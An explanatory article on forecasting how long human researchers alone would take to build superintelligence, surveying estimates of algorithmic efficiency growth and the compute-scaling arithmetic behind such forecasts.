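# Forecasting superintelligence from the pace of human AI research

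## What is a human-only forecast of superintelligence?

A human-only forecast of superintelligence is an estimate of how many years human researchers would need to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) if AI did none of the research. ASI means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The forecaster measures how fast people have improved AI so far, guesses how much more improvement is needed to get from some starting point to ASI, and divides that amount by the rate. The scenario is hypothetical because, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the International AI Safety Report, developers already use AI tools to write training code, design hardware and generate training data. The forecast is useful as a baseline to compare with AI-assisted research.

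The best-known version of the question comes from AI 2027, a scenario about the near future that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in April 2025. A supplement to it, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), describes a company that has just built a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding work of AI research as well as the company's best programmer, but much faster and in many copies. The company's next goal is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which does the whole job of the best human researcher, including choosing what to try. Suppose the staff cannot use the coder to speed up their work, get new hardware, hire, or train any system with more computation than they used to train the coder. The question is how long they would take to build the SAR by improving only the software, which includes the algorithms, the data and the training methods.

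Kokotajlo and Lifland ask the same question about two later steps, the second of which ends at ASI. They count a system as ASI only if, at every cognitive task, its lead over the best human professional is twice that professional's lead over the median professional. Their median answers for the separate steps range from a few years to most of a century.

Researchers working "without AI" still have AI in the laboratory, because it is what they study. In their appendix, Kokotajlo and Lifland allow AI a "static role". Researchers may run experiments on models, have a model generate training data, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one. They may not let AI write the experiments, propose ideas or improve the training process.

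### The units: compute, efficiency and orders of magnitude

To say how far away ASI is, a forecaster needs a unit, and the usual one comes from the cost of training.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A data centre that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second takes 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. According to Bengio and colleagues, the largest training runs have probably passed that total, and training compute for the biggest models grows about fivefold a year.

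Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If one year's methods take 3 × 10²⁵ operations to reach a certain test score and the next year's take 10²⁵, efficiency has tripled. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than its earlier model GPT-4.5, but which does better on a range of tests. The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because better data can also reduce the compute needed. "Software progress" is a wider term for every improvement that does not come from more compute.

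Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If a company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, using methods three times as efficient as those of the reference date, its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The old methods would have needed three times as much training compute to produce the same model. If the company's training compute then grows fivefold and its efficiency triples again, its effective compute rises fifteenfold, to 4.5 × 10²⁷ operations.

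Numbers like these are easier to handle as orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so a gain of 1,000 times is three OOMs. The number of OOMs in a gain is its base-10 logarithm, so a threefold gain is 0.48 OOM and a sixfold gain is 0.78. As gains multiply from year to year, their OOMs add, so two years of threefold gains make a ninefold gain, or 0.95 OOM.

Forecasters adopted effective compute because it measures better software and bigger computers in the same unit. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the idea through Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent amount of extra compute, and arrived at a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the cognitive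 work people do. A human-only forecast of ASI uses the same unit to predict a milestone beyond AGI.

### Distance divided by rate

The simplest forecast is then a single division:

time = distance ÷ rate

with the distance in OOMs and the rate in OOMs a year. Suppose that ASI lies 6 OOMs of effective compute beyond the starting point, and that training compute stays where it is, so that efficiency has to supply all six. If efficiency triples every year, the wait is 6 ÷ 0.48, or 12.6 years. If it rises sixfold every year, the wait is 6 ÷ 0.78, or 7.7 years.

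The distance of 6 OOMs is made up for this example, but the two rates have published sources. The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls the canonical paper on the subject. The sixfold rate appears in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*.

Doubling the yearly factor from three to six shortens the wait by only about 39%, because the wait is inversely proportional to the factor's logarithm. An error in the distance to ASI affects the forecast more. Each order of magnitude the forecaster leaves out adds 2.1 years at the slower rate and 1.3 years at the faster one, and nobody knows how to measure that distance.

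The division also depends on some assumptions that are easy to miss.

It assumes, to begin with, that the rate stays constant. People achieved the past gains while their resources were growing quickly, and there is a standard argument that the gains would shrink if the growth stopped. *Takeoff Forecast* builds in diminishing returns for this reason. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the argument into an equation from the economics of innovation. Call the efficiency multiplier A and the compute available for experiments E. Then

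dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where β and λ are positive numbers. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. As A rises, the denominator rises with it, so each further percentage gain is harder to come by. A steady rate therefore needs ever more experiment compute. With E fixed and β equal to 1, a tenfold gain in efficiency would cut the growth rate to a tenth of what it had been. If anything like this holds, 12.6 years is too short for a laboratory with frozen resources, perhaps by a lot.

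The division also assumes that humans produced the past gains. This is close to true for the years before capable coding models, but doubtful for the latest data. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. A forecaster who fits a line through such a period and treats its slope as the human rate will get a human-only time that is too short.

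The last and strangest assumption is that the distance to ASI can be measured in compute at all. Tom Davidson made this premise explicit in a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. His framework supposes that some amount of compute, however enormous, would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020, provided experts had a few years to experiment with it. If so, the gap between that amount and the compute used in today's training runs can be expressed in OOMs. Measuring the distance to ASI in the same way requires assuming that today's methods would also produce ASI with enough compute.

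Kokotajlo and Lifland doubt that efficiency figures capture this kind of gap. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years and still not play as well as the best chess programs. Similarly, existing training methods may be unable to produce some capabilities on any budget. The gap in orders of magnitude would then be infinite, although a researcher with the right new idea might close it quickly.

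The chess example illustrates two ways to measure progress in algorithms. The backward-looking measure is how much less compute the algorithms of 2025 need to match an AI from 2015, and the forward-looking measure is how much more compute the algorithms of 2015 would need to match an AI from 2025. The usual picture of effective compute gives the same answer for both, because it assumes that a software improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every level of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls that picture oversimplified, since the reduction can depend on how much compute goes into the training run. Researchers have mostly used the backward-looking measure, but a forecast of ASI needs the forward-looking one.

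### Fixed resources, growing resources, and help from AI

Much confusion about these forecasts comes from conflating three situations. Human researchers may work without AI help and with a fixed staff and fixed hardware, as in the AI 2027 thought experiment. They may work without AI help while staff and hardware keep growing, which is roughly how the field advanced until AI began to contribute. Or they may work with AI, as they do now.

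The table below uses an invented distance of 6 OOMs to show how much the forecasts can differ. It accounts for growing resources by adding the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Bengio and colleagues report. It accounts for help from AI with an assumed fourfold speedup in software progress, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic.

| Who does the research, and with what | Years if efficiency triples yearly | Years if it rises sixfold yearly |
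|---|---|---|
| Humans alone, fixed resources | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Humans alone, training compute growing fivefold a year | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Humans helped by AI (four times the speed), fixed hardware | 3.1 | 1.9 |

The top row is the least reliable because it applies a rate that people reached with growing resources to people whose resources are not growing. A careful forecaster would lower that rate first. The middle row needs no such correction while resources keep growing, but that growth depends on money, chips and electricity, and experts disagree about how long it will last. At the slower rate, larger training runs alone cut the wait by more than half, without any research by AI.

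Even AI 2027 does not fully distinguish fixed from growing resources. The main text of its takeoff forecast fixes the number of human researchers, but the appendix, to which Kokotajlo and Lifland refer readers for details of the no-AI condition, has research staff and compute follow their historical growth trends. They wanted a baseline that would not change with a company's hiring decisions, because a company that dismissed its human researchers would otherwise seem to get a larger boost from its AI. Still, the difference between a fixed staff and a growing one would become large over a human-only period of decades.

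### What the number is for

A human-only forecast estimates when superintelligence would arrive if nobody used AI to do AI research. Forecasters work out this date mostly because the speed-up from AI is defined relative to research without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland define their progress multiplier as the number of weeks of work without AI that would achieve as much as one week with it. If the multiplier were constant, dividing the human-only time by it would give the calendar time. In practice it rises as the AI improves, so they simulate the rise instead of dividing once. For any given multiplier, if the human-only time is twice as long as the forecaster thought, the wait with AI is also twice as long.

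The same baseline is missing when outsiders try to judge how much AI is speeding up a real company. METR could compare Anthropic's pace with earlier years, but how much of the change AI caused depends on what the staff would have achieved without it, and nobody tested that. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Readers cannot easily narrow that range because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

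A human-only forecast can also inform policy. If the danger comes from AI doing AI research, the gap between the human-only time and the AI-assisted time suggests how much time the world would gain by keeping AI out of that research. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* argues that a runaway feedback loop becomes far more probable if companies choose to automate AI research. Some of the people who would automate it are worried too. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds its own successors unsupervised. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes letting the public track how much of AI research is done by AI.

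At the slower rate in the table, keeping AI out of research adds nine and a half years, from 3.1 to 12.6, but only if hardware stays frozen in both cases. A rule that barred AI from research but let companies build larger data centres would give the middle row's figure, 5.1 years. Anyone who quotes a human-only figure as the benefit of such a rule is therefore also assuming a cap on compute, which is a separate policy with its own enforcement problems.

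The AI Futures Project has since moved from forecasting to recommending a delay. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan under which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The ten-year delay is not a human-only forecast, because it comes from a package of measures that includes making all AI research public and a regime in which the powers could destroy one another's computing hardware.

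## How fast have AI algorithms improved?

The best-known estimates of how fast AI algorithms have improved are threefold and sixfold a year, but there are many others. Epoch AI collected the published estimates in February 2026 for *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and the error bars on those estimates together ran from about 1.1 times to 300 times a year. Improving by six orders of magnitude would take 145 years at the bottom of that range and less than two and a half years at the top. Some of the disagreement is noise, but a good deal of it comes from researchers measuring different things and calling them all algorithmic progress.

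### Holding performance fixed

The simplest method starts with a level of performance that some system has already reached, such as a test score. The researcher estimates how much compute it took to train each later system that did at least as well, and keeps only the systems that needed less than any before them. The researcher then plots the logarithm of compute against the date and fits a straight line. The line's downward slope is the rate of progress in OOMs a year.

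Suppose the first model to reach some score, in 2023, took 10²⁵ operations. In 2024 another developer reaches it with 2 × 10²⁴, and in 2025 a third reaches it with 5 × 10²³. The base-10 logarithms of these figures are 25, 24.3 and 23.7, and the line through them falls by 0.65 a year. Efficiency has therefore grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year, and the compute needed has halved about every five and a half months. Papers on this subject often give the halving time instead of the yearly factor.

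*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applied this method to image recognition. It used as its fixed level the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, retrained AlexNet and a series of later networks from open-source code and counted the operations each needed to reach that accuracy. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, an early version of ShuffleNet 21 times less, and EfficientNet, from 2019, 44 times less. The compute needed halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7 times a year. They gave no confidence interval for this rate.

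The measured gain depended heavily on small choices about training. Many of the networks reached AlexNet's level just as the standard training schedule cut the learning rate, the size of the adjustments a network makes as it trains. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule, the measured efficiency often rose by a factor of two to four, although the networks' final accuracy hardly changed. AlexNet itself reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

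Progress was faster on the few other tasks Hernandez and Brown looked at. In translation, a 2017 transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, which means the compute needed halved every six months. OpenAI's second attempt at the video game Dota 2 came two months after its first and took a fifth of the compute. Hernandez and Brown warned against reading much into the Dota 2 result, because it came from a single team over a short period.

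The bigger difficulty is that the halving time can depend on the level chosen. Hernandez and Brown tried a second level, the accuracy of the stronger network ResNet-50, and got a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as before. But Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, got halving times of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy (counting only the network's first guess), 6.7 months at 80%, and 0.67 months at 88%. The 88% result would mean a gain of roughly 250,000 times a year.

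Better algorithms account for only part of the progress toward a low performance target, since early networks could have reached it with somewhat more compute. They account for nearly all of the progress toward a high target, which early networks might never have reached with any realistic amount of compute.

### Letting a later date act like more compute

Erdil and Besiroglu's remedy was to use every model in the data, whatever its score. To do this they borrowed from scaling laws, which are equations that predict a model's error from the resources that went into training it. A scaling law with a time term looks like this in its simplest form:

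error = A ÷ (C × e^(g·t))^α

C is training compute, t is the number of years since a reference date, and α sets how quickly the error falls as compute grows. The part in the brackets is effective compute. If g is zero, a model from 2023 does no better than one from 2013 with the same compute. If g is 1, effective compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every year even when actual compute stays the same, so it doubles every 8.3 months. The researcher collects models whose error, compute and date are known and finds the values of A, α and g that fit them best, without having to pick a threshold.

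Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a more elaborate version, with separate terms for compute and for the number of training images, to a dataset of 124 vision models tested on ImageNet. They estimated that efficiency doubled every 8.95 months, which means it grew by a factor of 2.5 each year. The 95% confidence interval is very wide, from 3.55 to 25.4 months, or a yearly factor of between 1.4 and just over ten. They think Hernandez and Brown got a slower rate partly because AlexNet's accuracy was so easy to reach, and partly because retraining old networks with modern software gives them some of the benefit of later improvements.

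Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took the method to text. They gathered about 231 usable models, dating from 2012 to 2023, from some 200 papers and from 25 evaluations they ran themselves. Their measure of performance was how well a model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in two collections of Wikipedia articles and in the Penn Treebank, an older set of texts. Their preferred equation was

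L = A ÷ (N^α × e^(γt)) + B ÷ (D^β × e^(δt))

where L is the prediction error, N is the model's size, measured by its number of adjustable parameters, and D is the amount of training text. Later models can get more out of each parameter (γ) or out of each word of text (δ).

The fitted values were α = 0.068, γ = 0.004, β = 0.040 and δ = 0.036. The doubling time for effective model size is (α ÷ γ) × ln 2, or 11.8 years, and the doubling time for effective data is (β ÷ δ) × ln 2, or about nine months. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times data, so the two growth rates add, and effective compute doubles about every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on many random resamples of their data to measure the uncertainty, and got a median doubling time of 8.4 months with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. That is growth of 2.7 times a year, which people usually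 round to three, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3.

The split between parameters and data is much less certain than the total. Neither γ nor δ differs from zero by a statistically significant amount. When one is higher in a resample, the other is lower, and only their combination is stable.

The total held up reasonably well when Ho and colleagues varied the equation. They tried about 90 versions, and the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months. They also checked the result with the simple method and found that the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, GPT-2 and Gopher halved every 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months respectively.

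The trend found by Ho and colleagues implies that, over nine years, better algorithms were worth 22,000 times more compute. They are wary of this figure because they could not find a gain of even 10,000 times anywhere in their data. One possible explanation is that some improvements only help in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that support this.

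A more general weakness of a time term is that g captures the effect of everything that changed over the years, apart from the resources in the equation. Ho and colleagues, for example, could not separate better algorithms from cleaner training text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the method with the Solow residual, economists' estimate of technical progress, which is the growth in output that labour and capital can't explain. Developers also made their models bigger and their algorithms better at the same time, which makes it hard to estimate how much each contributed.

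Some companies have better algorithms than others at any given time, but an equation in which algorithms depend only on the date leaves out these differences. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers can need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that ignoring such differences could bias the estimate heavily in either direction. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, the lead author of the language-model study, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and conceded that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. If that means a ninth of 0.43 OOM a year, covering 6 OOMs would take about 125 years.

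### Many tests on one scale

By 2023 language models were outgrowing their tests within a year or two, so no single test could track progress for long. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which appeared in December 2025, gets around this by placing models and tests on a common scale. (A benchmark is a standard test for AI models.) The equation is

score = σ(s × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, s is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty gets 50%. The S shape allows for the fact that a very hard test cannot tell two weak models apart, and a very easy test cannot tell two strong ones apart.

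The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with fewer than four scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were tested on both, much as chess players who have never met can be ranked through shared opponents. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, on its high-effort setting, scores 2.65. The score of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year.

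To work out how much of this came from algorithms, the researchers assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. This is where the study improves on Ho and colleagues. A developer sometimes releases a family of models in several sizes, all trained by the same recipe. Within a family the algorithms do not change, so any difference in capability must come from compute, and the slope of the line through the family gives k without any need to divide the credit statistically.

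Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had good enough data, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. To get the same improvement from compute alone, ln F would have to rise by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77. This means multiplying compute by 5.9, which rounds to the sixfold figure.

Twelve models is a small sample, and the three families give different results. LLaMA 2 implies a gain of about 4 times a year, and LLaMA 3.1 implies about 20. Including statistical error, the range is 1 to 50 times a year, where 1 means no progress. The researchers say they trust the LLaMA 3.1 result less but had no strong reason to drop it.

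Estimating k from every model with known compute lowers the gain to a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.1 to 6.5. This estimate is probably too low, because models with more compute tend to be newer and have better algorithms, so the method counts some of the gain from algorithms as a gain from compute. A third variant follows the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, and gives a factor of nine a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

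As a direct check, the researchers went back to matching models by capability. They took slices of the capability scale 0.3 units wide and, in each one, found the first model and the later models that set new records for low compute. Ten slices had enough models to fit a line. The yearly gains in compute efficiency ranged from 2 times to 400 times, with a median of about 10. The researchers put this analysis in an appendix because they did not trust it, and they gave an example of how it can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Treating that difference as a month of algorithmic progress and compounding it for a year gives a gain of 244 million times.

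The study also estimates how fast better algorithms alone would have raised capability if training compute had stayed fixed, which is closer to what a human-only forecast needs. The estimate is about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the actual speed of the frontier. Matching models by compute instead of by capability gave a median of 0.4, with individual results from 0.1 to 1.6.

### The case for sixtyfold

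In the same month, Scher, a researcher at MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), argued in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that the simple method should be taken more seriously, because the elaborate one depended on a dozen LLaMA models.

Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. For every fifth point on the index, Scher found the models that had reached that score with record-low compute and fitted a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed fell by 1.21 orders of magnitude (16-fold) a year. An average weighted by Scher's confidence in each line gave 1.76 orders of magnitude (57-fold), which is rounded up in the paper's title. Estimates from individual lines ranged from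 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show the kind of jump behind these numbers. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat it with about 7.8 × 10²³ training operations, 11 times fewer. If that pace continued, the computation needed to reach the same performance would fall 47-fold in a year.

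But the newer model is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. It produced around 60 million tokens (pieces of words) on the index's tests, against 8.5 million for the older model, so some of the compute saved in training was used to run the model instead. The two models' scores were very close in their base form, before training to reason or follow instructions. That is still a real gain, because the newer model used a tenth of the compute.

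A critic objected that the result depended on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. The critic said both developers had used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make later models look very efficient by comparison. Without those two models, the critic argued, the estimate should fall to roughly what earlier studies had found.

Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell from 57x to 44x a year, and the median stayed at 16x. Several levels of the index where neither model had set a record also showed gains of 16x to 26x. The critic withdrew the claim but noted that removing just two data points had lowered the average a lot, and that the median is the safer figure.

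I think the critic's other complaint still holds after the exchange: catching up with Grok is different from catching up with the most efficient laboratories, and an average of the two doesn't accurately describe either.

 

Scher and the critic disagreed more about the method than about the number. Scher predicted that matching a strong model from September 2025 would take 20 times less compute a year later, and the critic predicted about 13 times less. Scher's overall estimate for how quickly the compute needed to catch up falls is also 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Both accept that newer models may score higher partly because developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind.

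### Catching up and moving the frontier

Almost all of these rates describe how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's performance has fallen. They don't measure how quickly the best performance has improved.

A developer who is catching up has several advantages that the first developer lacked. A follower can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its parent model's capability with 3% of the training compute. A follower also knows that the goal is achievable, and may know roughly how the leader got there.

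*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* offers some evidence that the gap is large. At the frontier, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period the paper covers, while the algorithmic improvements that developers shared were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Better techniques had their largest effects in models below the frontier.

Hernandez and Brown argued for a bias in the other direction. Their measurements started with AlexNet, so they missed AlexNet's own contribution, and nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match it. They guessed that scaling up an early game-playing system until it matched AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo used. On this view, the biggest gains come just before a capability first appears, so measurements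 that start once it has appeared miss them.

A catch-up rate could therefore overstate or understate progress at the frontier. For recent language models, it seems more likely to overstate it, since followers now have excellent models to distil. Distillation doesn't help with reaching ASI, because there is no superintelligence to distil.

The catch-up rate is the right one for regulators because, as *The Closing Window* (2026) points out, a rule covering only training runs above a certain size has to keep lowering its threshold as dangerous models take less compute to reproduce. The paper gives a range of estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, but the two ends measure different things. The lower estimate covers only progress up to 2023 in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, while the upper one includes everything developers did afterwards to improve their models.

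### The rates side by side

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithms improve by a factor of about four a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports an experimental estimate of 1.6 a year with training data and model size held fixed, which leaves out gains from better data. In February 2026, Epoch AI's Ho gave a personal best guess of ten a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, for all training including the later stages. Ho added that this guess might change from day to day.

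The table converts each rate to OOMs and applies it to the same invented distance of 6 OOMs. Brackets show the interval or range each source gives.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | OOMs a year | Years to cover 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Experiments with data and model size fixed | 1.6× | 0.20 | 29 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 0.23 | 27 |
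| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classification | 2.5× (1.4–10) | 0.40 | 14.9 (5.9–42) |
| Ho and colleagues | Language-model pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3) | 0.43 | 14.0 (7.5–24) |
| Amodei | Personal guess, 2025 | 4× | 0.60 | 10.0 |
| Epoch AI, *Rosetta Stone* | Most capable models | 6× (1–50) | 0.78 | 7.7 (3.5–never) |
| Epoch AI, *Rosetta Stone* | Models with the best algorithms | 9× (3–40) | 0.95 | 6.3 (3.7–12.6) |
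| Epoch AI, *Rosetta Stone* | Direct check on matched models | 10× (2–400) | 1.00 | 6.0 (2.3–20) |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Best guess, all training | 10× (2–50) | 1.00 | 6.0 (3.5–20) |
| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 1.21 | 5.0 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 57× | 1.76 | 3.4 |

Newer estimates tend to be higher, which could mean progress has sped up. But the newer studies also count more kinds of improvement, and the highest figures are for catching up to existing capabilities. Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration within their own data. Whichever year they chose as a dividing line, they estimated faster progress after it than before, but the difference was usually small.

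Forecasters have started to use the higher figures. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the sixfold estimate and treats tenfold annual growth as a low-end figure for efficiency and computing resources combined.

Sources still disagreed in late 2026 about how fast AI algorithms were improving. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated whether AI could keep accelerating its own development with no new hardware or staff. The rate of efficiency progress affected the result more than all the other inputs combined. The acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest rates, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. According to Tadepalli, sources disagree about this rate by an order of magnitude, more than about any other input.

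A human-only forecast is off by more years if algorithms improve more slowly than assumed than if they improve faster. If a forecaster assumes a sixfold improvement each year and the truth is 57-fold, the 6 OOMs take 4.3 years less than expected. If the truth is 2.7-fold, they take 6.3 years more, and if it is 1.6-fold, nearly 22 years more. Rounding 2.7 up to three, as most people do, shortens the forecast by 1.4 years.

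## What produced the gains, and do they carry over to new capabilities?

Ho and colleagues' trend for language models adds up to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They estimated it from a time term in an equation, so it does not identify the inventions responsible. To find them, Hans Gundlach and a team at MIT rebuilt older language models and measured how much compute later improvements saved. They reported the results in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, released in November 2025 and revised in 2026. They could explain only part of the 22,000-fold gain, and most of that part came from two changes that save more compute in larger training runs. If they are right, much of the past progress depended on growing compute, so a forecast that holds compute fixed can't simply reuse the historical rate.

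### Removing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an older version, retrained the network, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. The network needed 1.67 times as much compute with an older method of adjusting the parameters during training, 1.87 times as much when signals were rescaled after each layer instead of before it, 1.44 times as much with an older way of encoding word order, and 1.17 times as much with an older activation function. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed the compute needed by less than 5%.

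Multiplying such numbers together exaggerates the total. When the team reverted four components at once, the actual loss was 1.33 times, while multiplying the individual losses gave 3.55 times. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because the old parts worked reasonably well together.

The team also trained an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time while keeping a running memory. LSTMs were standard before transformers appeared in 2017. In training runs of about 10¹⁵ operations, the modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. The team used published estimates for improvements it could not test well: 2 times for "mixture of experts" (a design that uses only part of the network for each word), 3 times for better training text, and 1.6 times for better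 ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these four gains come to about 76, which falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 290.

### How one invention can look like steady progress

The team then trained both kinds of network at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the prediction error, C is training compute, and 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α, which sets how quickly the error falls as compute grows, was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer with the older components, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The switch from LSTMs to transformers had therefore raised α a lot, and the small improvements since 2017 had barely changed it.

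Suppose, in round numbers, that the removable error falls as C^(−0.06) for an old design and as C^(−0.09) for a new one, and that the two do equally well at 10¹⁴ operations. Since 0.09 ÷ 0.06 = 1.5, the old design's compute must then grow by 1.5 orders of magnitude to match each order of magnitude added to the new design's.

| Compute used by the new design | Compute the old design needs to match it | Saving |
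|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | none |
| 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ | 10× |
| 10¹⁸ | 10²⁰ | 100× |
| 10²² | 10²⁶ | 10,000× |

Suppose a developer adopts the new design and makes no further algorithmic improvements, but trains with five times as much compute every year. The saving over the old design grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year. Anyone comparing the developer's models with the old design would see rapid algorithmic progress, but that progress would stop if the compute stopped growing.

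Improvements of this kind are called scale-dependent. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues had already suggested in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) that the switch to transformers might be one. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a smaller example, multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Multi-query attention does little for small models and a lot for large ones, whereas layer normalization helps at every size.

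The second big change in the MIT study corrected a mistake in a rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. With ten times the compute, the rule recommended a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model showed that both should grow by about 3.2 times. The old rule wasted little compute at the scales Kaplan had tested, but it wasted more in bigger training runs.

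Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted by a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is a factor of 3,360, or 2.1 a year, compared with the 2.8 a year they attribute to Ho and colleagues. Transformers and the Chinchilla correction supplied 88% of the combined gain, measured in orders of magnitude. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions or an error in their own exponents could explain the difference.

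Such an error is quite possible. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, and the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the data. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. The paper's first version gave a total of 6,930. The correction for Chinchilla also assumes that developers followed the old rule until 2022, which is unclear for many models.

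GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If methods become ten times more efficient each year, as Ho guesses, DeepSeek-V3's should be a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. In Epoch AI's review, Ho called the extrapolation heroic but still gave the argument quite a lot of weight, though it counts against his own estimate.

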